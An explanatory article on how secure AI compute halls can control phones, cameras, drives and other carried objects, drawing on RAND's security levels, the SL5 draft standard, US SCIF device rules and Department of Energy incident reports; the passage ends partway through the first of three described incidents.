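# Controls on Phones, Cameras and Carried Objects in Secure Compute Halls

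## What the controls are and what they are meant to stop

Carried-object controls are the rules, searches and devices that limit what people bring into a secure space and take out of it. Airports use them against weapons, prisons against phones and drugs, and mints against the theft of gold. At sites that hold secret information, the concern is usually an ordinary object such as a phone or a USB stick, which can carry data out of the building even if the owner monitors every network connection.

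A compute hall is a room or building of servers and AI chips where a developer trains or runs models. A thief might want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which often take up a terabyte or more. A thief might also want a compact secret, meaning valuable information small enough to photograph, write down or remember, such as an encryption key or a training method. Stealing weights takes storage and time at a working connection, while stealing a compact secret may take only a camera or a good memory. The research institute RAND has proposed graded security levels for AI developers, and the US government keeps phones out of its classified facilities, but developers publish little about how they search people at the doors of their halls. Most of the evidence comes from other workplaces where staff handle something small and valuable.

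### The objects and the rooms

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a portable electronic device (PED) as one that can store, record or transmit text, images, video or audio. Its examples include laptops, cell phones, pagers, cassette recorders and "watches with input capability". The list is dated, but the definition still works because it depends on what a device can do. Ownership makes no difference, since an employer's laptop has a microphone too. *Request for Policy Clarification* (Callahan, 2023), a memo from the US Department of Energy's security office, confirmed that the department's use of the term covers government-owned devices as well as personal ones.

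Removable media are storage that a person can detach and carry away, such as a USB stick, memory card, disc or drive. The category overlaps slightly with PEDs. In a separate glossary entry, NIST classes a device that can only store data, and cannot process or transmit it, as a portable storage device, not a mobile device. A memory card cannot take or send a photograph, so it is a danger only in the hands of someone who can connect it to a machine.

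"Controlled article" is a term used by the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The department's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) counted any PED that could record information or transmit data as a controlled article, and required staff to get written approval before taking one into a security area. It classed explosives, weapons and illegal drugs separately, as prohibited articles. A controlled article is harmless in itself, and a site often has good reason to let one in, so the control is prior approval rather than a ban.

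The Department of Energy replaced that order in August 2026. Under its *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), each site now sets its own rules for controlled articles and for entry and exit screening, in a security plan that a federal official approves. Contractors remain bound by the older terms until their contracts are formally changed. Two laboratories may therefore come to treat the same smartwatch differently.

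A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) is a room in the US system accredited for the most closely held classified intelligence. SCIFs follow a standard shared across the intelligence agencies, and the 2026 order left them under federal policy.

### One technician's shift

The example here is a technician who replaces failed parts in a compute hall. The shift described is a composite of a weapons laboratory's phone rules and the practice of commercial server halls.

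The first control is a locker where employees leave their phones. At Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, employees may carry a personal phone through the hallways and break rooms of a Limited Area, the Department of Energy's basic zone for classified work, if they switch off Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. They must leave it behind before entering any part marked as Secure Space, according to the laboratory's *Who and What Can Go Where?* (2023). The locker is meant to stop phones from recording by camera or microphone, or transmitting from inside the space. An outsider who has taken control of a phone can make it do both without its owner knowing, so the locker also protects the site from an honest employee's compromised phone.

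The technician also has to consider the other items in their pockets. Sandia National Laboratories' *Controlled Articles* allows calculators, simple radios and one-way car key fobs. It places the same restrictions on Bluetooth key fobs as on phones, and many people don't know which kind of fob they own.

The next control is the entry search. Microsoft requires prior approval and a full-body metal detection screening before anyone enters a datacenter floor, and it allows in only approved devices. The search catches a phone that a technician forgot to leave in the locker. It also addresses a third loss, copying to storage, because a thief needs something to copy the files onto.

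The technician may need a diagnostic instrument that is itself a small computer with memory, and so has some of the abilities for which the site bans phones. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards for US government systems, tells organizations to approve and monitor maintenance tools, partly because a tool can carry malicious code in. Equipment can also carry information out, so before it leaves, staff should verify that it holds none of the organization's information, or else wipe it, destroy it, keep it on site or obtain an explicit exemption. They can check what leaves against the records from tool control, the counting and recording of every tool and part that enters and leaves a work area.

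Among the racks, where technicians can reach the machines, most of the protection is in the equipment. Google (2024) plans for an attacker who already has legitimate access to the floor. The company removes or disables exposed ports, locks down the rest in firmware, encrypts stored data and sometimes encloses the racks. If a rack door alarm coincides with a signal that someone has opened a machine's case, software can stop the affected workloads, wipe sensitive data and cut the rack off from the network. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives less detail but says its servers can warn staff of an attempt to remove data and that they shut down automatically in a breach. Microsoft has video cameras on the front and back of every rack.

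Google concludes that an attacker who reaches a machine still cannot extract any data, but it is describing its own design and gives no test results. The claim covers only data inside the machine, not a password on a maintenance screen or a diagram taped to a cabinet.

The fourth loss is the removal of hardware. A technician who swaps a failed drive legitimately handles an object full of data. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) reports that Google scans a tag on every hard drive from the day it arrives until it is destroyed. Microsoft has two members of its operations team supervise any digital media that leaves the secured space.

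Exit screening is a search or scan of people and their belongings as they leave a secure space. Microsoft puts everyone through a second full-body metal detection as they leave the floor, then a final checkpoint at the building's exit. Google also has metal detectors at the exit from its floor, and ServeTheHome, a server hardware publication, says they are meant to stop people from taking hardware out without authorization. Exit screening can also catch copied data if guards find the item that holds it, but it can't stop data that a device has already transmitted or that a technician remembers. A guard who finds a memory card also can't tell by looking whether it is blank.

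### Rules, checks and barriers

Controls on phones, cameras and carried objects work in three ways. A rule forbids people from bringing an object in or from using it. A check is a search for the object. A technical barrier makes the object useless even if someone brings it in.

All three can apply to a single USB stick. The employer can forbid it, guards can search bags for it, and engineers can remove the port it would plug into. NIST's catalogue uses the looser phrase "technical and nontechnical controls" on media. Its examples of technical controls include putting a physical cage over a workstation's ports and disabling the ability to read from or write to devices such as USB sticks.

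Johns Hopkins APL, a defense research laboratory in Maryland, has a rule on photography with little enforcement. Its *Controlled Items Policy* lets people carry camera phones inside but forbids taking photographs without written permission from the security office. Microsoft similarly lets visitors to its server rooms carry a phone for emergency calls and notes, but forbids them to take photographs or plug the phone into a device. At Microsoft, however, an escort stays with each visitor and cameras cover the racks, so someone has a fair chance of noticing a violation.

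A rule that nobody checks mainly stops honest mistakes, because the people who obey it are mostly people who meant no harm. Someone who has decided to steal a training method has already accepted the risk of dismissal and prosecution, and an unchecked ban adds little to that risk. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview held by the University of Nebraska at Omaha, supports the point about honest mistakes. It suggests that better training or procedures may prevent unintentional harm, which it treats separately from deliberate theft and espionage. Unchecked rules are still worth having because once a site bans phones, a colleague who sees one in the hall can report a breach without having to guess at motives.

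The value of a check depends on how often and how well guards carry it out. The Department of Energy's 2021 order made inspections mandatory only in areas that protect the larger quantities of nuclear material. In Limited Areas, where the asset may be classified information alone, inspections could be random, and a federal official decided whether to have them at all. A compute hall more closely resembles a Limited Area.

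Random searches work much better against theft spread over many trips than against one photograph of a compact secret. Suppose guards search one departing worker in ten, and a search finds a hidden device eight times in ten. The chance of catching the device on any one exit is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent, so a thief who needs one trip gets through 92 percent of the time. If each exit is an independent draw, a thief who needs ten trips has a 0.92^10 chance of getting through every time, or about 43 percent. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any search rate below 100 percent.

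Barriers work without relying on a guard's attention or on the honesty of the employees they restrict, but each one stops only a narrow set of methods. Removing USB ports or encrypting drives does not stop someone from reading or photographing a screen. An employee also has to install and maintain the barriers, and the facility has to trust that person.

### Three kinds of people

For these controls, an insider is a person with authorized access who misuses it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the word more broadly for anyone who has or had authorized access or inside knowledge, including vendors, custodians and repair staff. It divides insider threats into unintentional and intentional ones, and treats collusion with outsiders as a subset of the malicious kind. CISA revised its longer guide for employers in 2026, adding material on access control and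 visitor screening, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Three cases cover most of the insider threats relevant to a hall that searches people at the door.

The forgetful employee, who walks in with a phone in a coat pocket, is probably by far the most common of the three. Almost any measure is enough to stop them, such as a sign, well-placed lockers or a colleague's remark. CISA separates accidents from negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it. Like the forgetful employee, the negligent one isn't trying to hide anything, but does need some prospect of a check.

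An insider acting alone wants to take something, perhaps out of a grievance or for use in a new job. This person has ordinary consumer devices and, more usefully, knows the routine, such as which guard is thorough and which door gets busy at shift change. Rules alone do little to stop this person. Checks can help a good deal by finding objects and deterring attempts, and barriers can remove the easy methods.

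A foreign intelligence service can supply an insider with purpose-built equipment, plan the theft over months and ask for one specific item, so that the insider runs the risk only once. A screening lane that reliably finds phones gives less assurance against an object designed to pass screening. Barriers are more effective, because even a professional cannot use a port that has been removed. But the service can respond by changing its target and asking for something the insider can simply read.

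People who make claims about these controls often do not say which of the three they mean. A site that confiscates two hundred phones in a year has good evidence that its checks catch forgetful people, but it has learned very little about the other two.

### Prevention and its price

Anyone considering such controls for a hall faces the questions of how much loss they prevent and how much they burden the people who work there.

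It is hard to tell how well the controls prevent theft because a prevented theft leaves no record. If guards find nothing, there may be no thieves or the search may be poor. Tests in which staff plant prohibited objects and count how many the guards find provide better evidence. They give an estimate of the detection probability, which is the chance that a check finds a prohibited object that is present. Court cases also help because they sometimes reveal exactly how someone got material out, but they cover only thieves who were caught.

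The burdens are easier to see, although sites seldom add them up. Staff queue, lose touch with their families during the day and submit to searches. Sandia asks anyone with a medical device that records or transmits to request a technical review at least 30 days before they need access to a Limited Area. The Department of Energy said it rewrote its rules in 2026 partly to remove "unnecessary burdens, delays, and expenses", which suggests that officials thought the burdens of some older requirements outweighed their benefits.

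Part of the burden of a check comes from its false alarm rate, the share of innocent people or harmless objects it flags. If 400 people leave a hall each day and the scanner wrongly flags 1 percent of them, guards stop four innocent people a day, or about a thousand over 250 working days. Real thefts might be years apart, so almost every alarm would be false, and guards who have learned this from experience may search people less carefully.

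## The RAND and SL5 proposals for AI developers, and what fits in a pocket

AI data centers don't yet have their own security standard. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by a US think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), suggests adapting an existing standard until someone writes one for them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until September 2026, analyzes the threats to purpose-built AI infrastructure and the gaps in its security. RAND and a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force make more specific proposals on phones, drives and searches, which developers are not obliged to follow.

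### RAND's levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 adds organized criminals and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop the standard operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

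Carried objects hardly feature at the first two levels. At level 1, the weights are mostly stored with ordinary cloud providers, whose guards keep strangers out. At level 2, the developer keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and the data center restricts and logs visitors. RAND notes that level 2 does not address insider threats, though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

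At level 3, RAND calls for at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines. Staff would also sweep the premises for unauthorized devices, for example monthly. Sweeps are meant to find devices left in the building, so they don't replace checking people. RAND doesn't generally ban phones at this level, but it wants personal phones either kept off the organization's network or held to similar security rules.

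Level 3 also bars even authorized staff from reading the weights directly, except under one of three arrangements. The developer can restrict them to software that its security team has certified as hard to abuse. It can let them run any code but cap how much data comes out, perhaps at 1 GB per researcher per month. Or it can put them in a room with an isolated network, where they can handle the weights freely while security staff make sure no electronic storage or other device enters or leaves.

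The isolated room depends almost entirely on carried-object controls. RAND limits it to 50 people and assumes that they can carry out only a little data in their heads or on paper. It also warns that keeping digital devices off people may become harder over time. A developer that chooses one of the other two arrangements could reach level 3 without searching anybody.

Level 4 introduces a general ban on bringing laptops, phones, USB sticks and other digital devices inside or near the "protected setup", which may be a single server or a whole data center. Phones must also be kept away from the wider network, with some exceptions for employees but none for guests. Inside the setup, engineers remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines and take out the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Nobody can reach the machines, alone or with one other person, without someone else's approval.

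At Level 4, RAND also asks for tests relevant to these controls. One hired team attacks the physical security of the setup, and another starts at the server and looks for any way to get the weights out. These tests would help a developer estimate its own detection probability.

At level 5, RAND wants protection equivalent to what the US government requires for intelligence kept in SCIFs. Nobody should work on the system alone, and staff should inspect the machines often, for example weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and unauthorized devices. No more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network where developers would train models, counting all routes, including drives and paper documents. Several people must approve each removal. The media must be encrypted, easy to destroy, and have at most a hundredth of the capacity needed to hold the full weights. RAND suggests optical discs.

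The capacity limit is clever because it reduces the loss even when the guard at the door misses a disc. For a 1 TB model, the largest permitted disc would hold 10 GB. Someone who smuggled one out would have 1 percent of the model, and RAND thinks it is unclear whether a piece that small is useful at all.

These measures came from interviews with 32 experts and a review of published material. The experts agreed less as the levels rose. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about output caps, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective.

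### RAND's levels for methods and ideas

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. It kept the same five types of attacker, which range from one person with several days and $1,000 to 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion. The measures for protecting insights are in addition to those for protecting model weights.

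Many of these insights are compact secrets, and some can be explained in a few lines of pseudocode or a short conversation. Workshop participants said that even some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Others are bulky, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The 2026 report lists 44 routes of attack. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder and surveillance from inside or outside the building.

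At level 3 for insights, the developer hardens devices and their ports and forbids external removable media such as USB sticks. It also bars staff from using personal devices for AI research, controls screen capture and the clipboard, and requires clear desks in sensitive areas. The ban on removable media comes one level earlier than RAND's ban for weights, which makes sense because a thief may need only one knowledgeable employee to take an insight.

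Level 3 bars using a personal phone for research but not having one in the room. From level 4, the developer keeps external devices out of secure research areas, bans wireless internet there, screens people as they leave, looks for unapproved connected devices and monitors radio signals. Exit screening can catch a device that only records, which emits little for radio monitoring to detect.

Level 5 requires isolated, hardened facilities with shielding against electronic emissions and the highest tier of physical protection, which in practice means something close to a SCIF. Staff who work on the most sensitive insights would do so only at approved sites, with limits on their travel and possibly on-site living quarters.

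All of this rests on expert judgment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, ten in person and ten remote. Participants answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores and adjusted the levels where the defenses looked too weak or too strong. Nobody tested a phone ban or an exit search to produce these numbers.

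Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. The experts also disagreed about whether the strictest measures justify the lost productivity. The lists are best read as informed guesses about what should work.

### What the SL5 draft requires at the door

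The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and wants leading AI developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) appeared in March 2026 as a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls. The draft places the protected machines, and every desk from which someone can access them, in Red Zones.

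The draft has three physical-protection controls. The first allows only people with the highest of five internal clearances to enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort by someone with that clearance, and the site logs what they do. A technician who replaces failed parts would probably need either an escort for every shift or the same clearance as the people who look after the weights.

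The second control is a vestibule with two interlocking doors at every entry and exit point, with sensors to stop one person from following another through. The vestibule establishes who is entering or leaving and how many people there are, but not what is in their pockets. It would still give guards a natural place to search people.

The third concerns the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, which a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes turn back into data. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding and filtered power. FAI finds that existing data center standards rarely recommend enough of this protection outside classified sites. Shielding should also stop a smuggled phone from transmitting out of the zone, so whoever brought it in has to carry the recording out past any search.

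The March draft's control on conferencing equipment bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones. This excludes phones, although the draft never mentions them by name. The control wouldn't keep out a memory card, which has no radio, camera or microphone.

The draft also has no rule on searching people or their bags on entry or exit, and it doesn't expressly adopt the US SCIF standards for searches. Under the draft, developers build to "an applicable subset" of those standards, which depends on whether they mainly fear the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of methods. Each developer's choice of subset would determine whether a SCIF's practices on phones and searches apply along with the construction rules.

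A reasonable explanation for the omission is that the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions are supposed to add the rest from US government baselines. A company can write a phone policy in a week but can't easily add shielding to a finished building. Exit screening is a harder case because it needs trained staff and floor space, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list it among the measures developers should start early.

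The company's own security chief or site manager would certify that a facility complies. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. This matters particularly for searches, because a manager who has to keep the hall running has some reason to accept a quick search.

### The bandwidth cap and the authorized drive

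Inside the Red Zones, the draft places the systems that touch the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can flow out of an enclave. If the model is far larger than anything the enclave legitimately needs to send, a limit high enough for daily work can still make stealing the model take years, whether or not anyone notices the theft.

The draft does not specify the limit. RAND's level 4 gives 5 percent of the size of the weights per year as an example. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB per second, and the whole model would take 20 years to leak.

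A thief may not need the whole model, though. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight, or learned number, is cut to 4 bits (half a byte). A copy with only some of the weights might also be useful. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its real size. At a tenth, the thief needs 100 GB, and the 20 years become two.

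The cap makes it harder to control what people carry out, because some legitimate work involves moving a lot of data and the draft requires any transfer above the limit to go on encrypted physical media. In one speculative example, a model trains at several sites at once and staff carry the day's updates between buildings on drives. A full set of updates has roughly one number per model parameter, so at one byte each, a trillion-parameter model would produce about 1 TB per exchange, 20 times what RAND would let out of its isolated network in a month. The two proposals don't strictly conflict, since RAND's limit covers data leaving the protected network and the draft's drives travel between protected sites. But a developer following the draft could authorize staff to carry a terabyte out of the company's most sensitive room.

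Exit screening then can't treat every drive as contraband. Guards need to check each drive against a record of authorized removals that lists the drive, who approved it and who is carrying it. Encryption protects the contents if a courier loses the drive, but it doesn't help if somebody loaded the wrong files or if the courier can also get the key. Different people should therefore handle the loading, the carrying and the key.

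RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a level 5 facility with less of this traffic. The facility would run finished models but not train them, and it would have one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software should give people fewer reasons to bring storage in, although someone will still have to replace failed parts. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable, but it now considers this narrower kind of facility buildable with proven technology. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make it unsuitable for general use.

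AI developers have contributed to these proposals. The SL5 draft thanks security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but notes that this does not imply endorsement. Such contributions fall short of a company publishing its own rules on devices. Google and Microsoft describe door controls, such as metal detectors, for datacenter floors, but many compact secrets are in the offices where researchers work.

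### How big the targets are

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A trillion parameters take up 2 TB at two bytes each, 1 TB at one byte, and 500 GB at 4 bits.

That much data fits in a pocket. MicroSD cards of 1 TB, about the size of a fingernail, have been on sale since 2019, and the largest server drives now hold more than 100 TB, enough for many copies of such a model. The physical size of the storage device therefore gives little protection, but the time a thief needs at a working connection does protect the weights. Writing 1 TB at 100 MB per second takes about 2.8 hours, during which the thief needs a working port and permission to read the files, and must go unchallenged.

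A camera is too slow for the same job. If one photograph of a screen captures 4 KB of text, copying 1 TB would take 250 million photographs, or about eight years at one per second.

A compact secret such as a 256-bit encryption key, by contrast, fits in one photograph or on a sticky note. The key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, the usual notation, in which each character stands for 4 bits.

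The table compares five targets. The pipeline is a hypothetical example with 30,000 lines of 40 characters each, and the cap is the 50 GB a year calculated above.

| Target | Size | Copying at 100 MB/s | Time to leak through the cap | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, one byte per parameter | 1 TB | 2.8 hours | 20 years | 250 million |
| The same weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.4 hours | 10 years | 125 million |
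| Code for a training pipeline | 1.2 MB | Under a second | 13 minutes | 300 |
| One-page account of a method | 4 KB | Under a second | 3 seconds | 1 |
| 256-bit key | 64 characters | Under a second | Under a second | 1 |

Under the cap, the weights would take 20 years to copy out, but the pipeline would take only 13 minutes. The cap was meant for weights, and a developer can't count on it to protect anything else. The pipeline is too long to remember and tedious to photograph, though someone left alone with a phone could take the 300 pictures in an afternoon. It would also fit easily on an ordinary modern memory card.

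### What encryption changes

RAND recommends encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit strength from level 2 upward. A technician who walks out with an encrypted drive has a terabyte of data that looks random, and no computer could search all 2^256 possible keys.

The thief now needs both the drive and the key, and the key is billions of times smaller. The two can also leave separately. Someone could photograph a key in March, and someone else could take a retired drive in June if its data was still encrypted under that key. Encryption therefore makes exit screening less critical for drives, but makes it more important to control the places where a person can see or copy the key.

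The best way to keep an encryption key from being photographed is to make sure nobody can see it. At level 2, the developer keeps its keys in a key management system so that they aren't left in readable form. At level 4, RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip creates and stores the key and decrypts the weights only inside itself. The software that runs there can't output the key, so a camera in the room can't capture it.

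Backup copies are the weak point. A company that fears losing its key may print it out and lock it in a safe, which makes the key something a person can carry again. RAND's level 5 forbids any alternative way to recover a key, so losing the key means losing the data. That is hard to accept for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Encrypting weights in storage also doesn't protect them while they are in use. A running model needs decrypted weights, and an insider with the right permissions can request a readable copy from the system. Confidential computing should prevent this too, but RAND noted in 2024 that the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that chip makers still left such attacks out of the threats they design against. Somebody who can open the case therefore remains a concern, which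 is one reason for the escorts.

### Which control suits which target

The most useful controls for protecting weights are those on the connection. A bandwidth cap, closed ports and limits on who can read the files can lengthen or prevent a theft that would otherwise take 2.8 hours. Exit screening is a second line of defense. It works better against server drives than against memory cards, which are much smaller and contain far less metal. Tracking every drive matters more if the drives aren't encrypted. A phone ban helps somewhat, mainly because the highest-capacity phones now store a terabyte or more and can plug into a port. If the ports are closed, the phone's camera doesn't threaten the weights.

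Operators should keep cryptographic keys in hardware that never displays them, which would protect the keys more than a camera ban across the whole hall. Where that isn't possible, a strict camera ban is most needed in the few rooms where a key can appear on a screen or on paper, and operators should change the key after any suspected breach.

Code is small enough to pass through a data-transfer cap meant for model weights and to fit on an ordinary USB stick, so closed ports and a ban on removable media provide most of the protection. A camera ban is also needed to prevent the slower method of photographing code on a screen.

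Methods are the hardest secrets to protect with controls at the door. A phone ban is useful because it prevents someone from taking a clear photograph of a whiteboard, which would be more exact than memory and could prove to a buyer that the secret is real. But the ban can't stop an engineer from remembering the idea and explaining it to a new employer. To address that risk, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, which limit how many people know the whole method.

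## The phone ban in US classified facilities

RAND's level 5 and the SL5 draft both borrow from the US government's rules for SCIFs. Those rules ban personal smartphones but allow officials to approve many other devices. Experience at Department of Energy sites shows that a device can easily stay in a classified room for a year or more, with or without approval.

### How a device gets into a SCIF

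The basic rule is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive requires every SCIF to meet uniform security standards but does not mention phones. The device rules are in chapter 10 of a much longer manual, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The manual sorts devices into three risk levels.

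| Risk level | What puts a device there | Examples | How it gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | It can't record or transmit | Calculators, receive-only radios and pagers | The accrediting official may simply allow it |
| Medium | It can record or transmit, but a technician can physically disable those features | Voice-only cell phones, tablets | The official may allow it after measures that bring the risk down to low |
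| High | It can record or transmit, and the risk is hard or impossible to remove | Smartphones, cameras, devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | As for medium risk, but only for official business and only if the government or a contractor owns it |

The manual bans personal smartphones indirectly. It classes them as high-risk devices, and the only exception at that level is for devices that the government or a contractor owns. In SCIFs outside the United States, the manual bans all personally owned portable devices that the chapter covers.

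The accrediting official, who certifies the room, also decides which devices may enter it. In the United States, that official must first have a risk assessment that addresses each vulnerability. A radio transmitter also needs a work-related justification and a review by a specialist in stray electronic signals. The decision covers only one agency's facilities, so a contractor who works for two agencies may need both to approve the same laptop.

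ICD 705 is stricter about waivers of its uniform security standards than Chapter 10 is about exceptions for devices. Only the head of the agency or one senior delegate can grant a waiver, and the delegate can't be the accrediting official. Chapter 10 does not require this separation. An AI developer that copied the SCIF rules would need to decide whether one person may both certify a hall and let devices into it. The SL5 draft already allows a company's own site manager to certify compliance, so letting the same manager grant exceptions would leave few independent checks.

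Agencies that admit medium-risk or high-risk devices must train the users every year. Users also sign an agreement that lets the government seize and examine the device without paying for any damage. Labels, registers of serial numbers and equipment that detects phones are optional.

The manual is weaker on when an approval ends. ODNI's 2005 rules, *Portable Electronic Devices in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, required every exception to last for a limited, specific time. ICD 705 replaced those rules in 2010. The current manual keeps their three risk levels almost word for word, but it calls for a defined period only when an agency waives the rules for a SCIF abroad.

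### What changed in 2025

ICD 705 allowed agencies to keep running older SCIFs under older standards until the rooms came up for re-accreditation. In May 2025, Tessa Dutko of ODNI told NISPPAC, a committee that advises the government on contractors' security, that such rooms made up at least half of all SCIFs (NISPPAC, 2025). Under a January 2025 memo, agencies were to have upgrade plans for these rooms by the end of 2025 and carry them out by the end of 2028.

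Dutko also described a rewrite of the whole set of standards. It would include new guidance in chapter 10 on reviewing medical devices, and a separate standard for data centers that support this kind of intelligence work. Cloud companies had seen a draft of the data center standard and warned that parts of it would be very hard to meet. The finished standard may be the government rule closest to the needs of a secure compute hall, although it is meant to protect intelligence, not model weights.

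Many contractors heard these changes described as a "new ICD 705". Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, called them the largest update to SCIF standards in 15 years and told landlords to expect much stricter radio shielding. Dutko describes only a deadline for old rooms and a set of drafts. Neither account includes a new rule on phones.

The government later dropped the deadline. In March 2026, contractors were still waiting for the main revised standard, according to meeting minutes from NISPPAC (2026). On May 4, 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a briefing from a property company, adds that the 2021 manual remains in force until a revision appears. In July, the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) still gave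 2028 as the deadline.

Some contractors also doubt that shielding is the best use of their money. According to NISPPAC's transcript of the March meeting, Christopher Stolkey, who represents industry on the committee, guessed that senior security leaders would spend an extra million dollars on insider threats, cybersecurity and supply chains before protection against stray signals. Contractors pay for the shielding, so they have a reason to play down its value. But Stolkey's ranking is still a reason to question the priorities in the SL5 draft, which makes shielding one of its three physical controls and leaves out searches.

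### Classified rooms outside the SCIF system

Much classified work takes place in rooms that are not SCIFs. The interagency Committee on National Security Systems issued Directive 510, *Directive on the Use of Mobile Devices Within Secure Spaces* (2017), for these rooms. Federal News Network reported that the directive covers information up to top secret and lets the official in charge of each space decide which devices to allow, if any. A companion instruction, CNSSI 1400, covers the same subject, and a military security checklist on STIG Viewer (2020) cites both.

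Directive 510 covers government-issued devices, and agencies typically ban personal ones outright, according to FEDweek. Emergency crews may bring their devices in, with an escort where possible. A compute hall would need a similar exception, because paramedics shouldn't have to stop to store their phones.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, turned the directive into its own rules in *Use of Mobile Devices Within National Nuclear Security Administration Secure Spaces* (2019). Sandia National Laboratories' *Mobile Devices* describes how the rules apply to staff. Phones must stay in storage locations marked with blue signs, and nobody may carry a phone through a prohibited area to reach a locker. The position of the lockers therefore matters as much as their number.

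If Sandia suspects that someone has misused a personal phone, investigators can confiscate it and ask for the passcode. They may wipe or destroy the phone, and the laboratory won't pay for it. An employee who refuses to give the passcode may lose the phone for good or face discipline. These powers help investigators find out what a phone recorded, but they could also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes, such as bringing in a phone they had forgotten in a jacket.

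### The Pentagon memo of May 2018

In early 2018, the Pentagon considered banning personal phones from the whole building. The review followed news that a map published by the fitness company Strava appeared to show where military personnel were exercising, but Stars and Stripes reported that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis was mainly worried that personal devices could record images or conversations in secure rooms.

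A total phone ban at the Pentagon proved impractical. More than 25,000 people worked there, including cleaners and restaurant staff, and many relied on their phones for family emergencies. The building also had public tours and many offices that handled nothing classified. The memo that Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed in May 2018 therefore restricted devices only in areas where people handled or discussed classified information. It covered only the Pentagon and its supporting facilities in Arlington County, Virginia.

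According to Baldor (2018) in *AP report*, the memo applied to portable devices that had their own power source and could transmit wirelessly, such as phones, laptops and smartwatches. People had to switch them off and leave them in containers outside the room. Staff had used rolling wooden containers for years, but the building now needed more metal lockboxes, partly because of concerns about fire and evacuation. Offices had six months to comply, but officials didn't yet know what the storage would cost.

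There were no exceptions for personal phones. Senior officials with government-issued devices could get them approved if the camera, microphone and wireless functions could be disabled. The memo exempted devices with very little storage or transmission capability, including key fobs for cars, home alarms and medical alerts. Medical devices needed individual approval.

Accounts of the rule on fitness trackers differ slightly. Defense One's *DOD tightens rules on personal mobile devices* reported that the policy permitted trackers without a camera, microphone, cellular connection or Wi-Fi. Baldor reported that the memo did not cover trackers with neither a microphone nor any wireless technology, and that officials were still writing a separate policy for them. The difference matters for trackers with Bluetooth, because Defense One did not list Bluetooth among the forbidden features.

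The Pentagon planned to enforce the ban with random inspections in classified areas. If inspectors found an unauthorized phone, they could examine it for photographs and sound recordings. Violators could lose their security clearance or their access to the building, and Defense One also mentioned fines and administrative discipline. Military personnel could face criminal punishment under military law.

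Losing a clearance can end a career, so the penalties gave ordinary employees a strong reason to use the lockboxes. Neither Baldor nor Defense One reported how often inspections would happen. Annual inspections would do little to stop someone who meant to bring a phone in for ten minutes.

### Three failures at Department of Energy sites

The best public evidence of how such rules work in practice is the Department of Energy's four-page bulletin *Managing Controlled Articles in Security Areas* (2025). The department's enforcement office had noticed a rise over several years in incidents where unapproved devices entered classified areas and stayed there for long periods. The bulletin describes three cases without naming the sites.

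In one case, an employee installed two test cameras in a vault-type room, which is a secured room for classified material. The cameras pointed at computer terminals authorized to process classified information and sent video over an unclassified network. Somebody reported this to the site's incident program, but nobody investigated, and the cameras stayed for more than a year. The site held an inquiry and removed them only after a second report.

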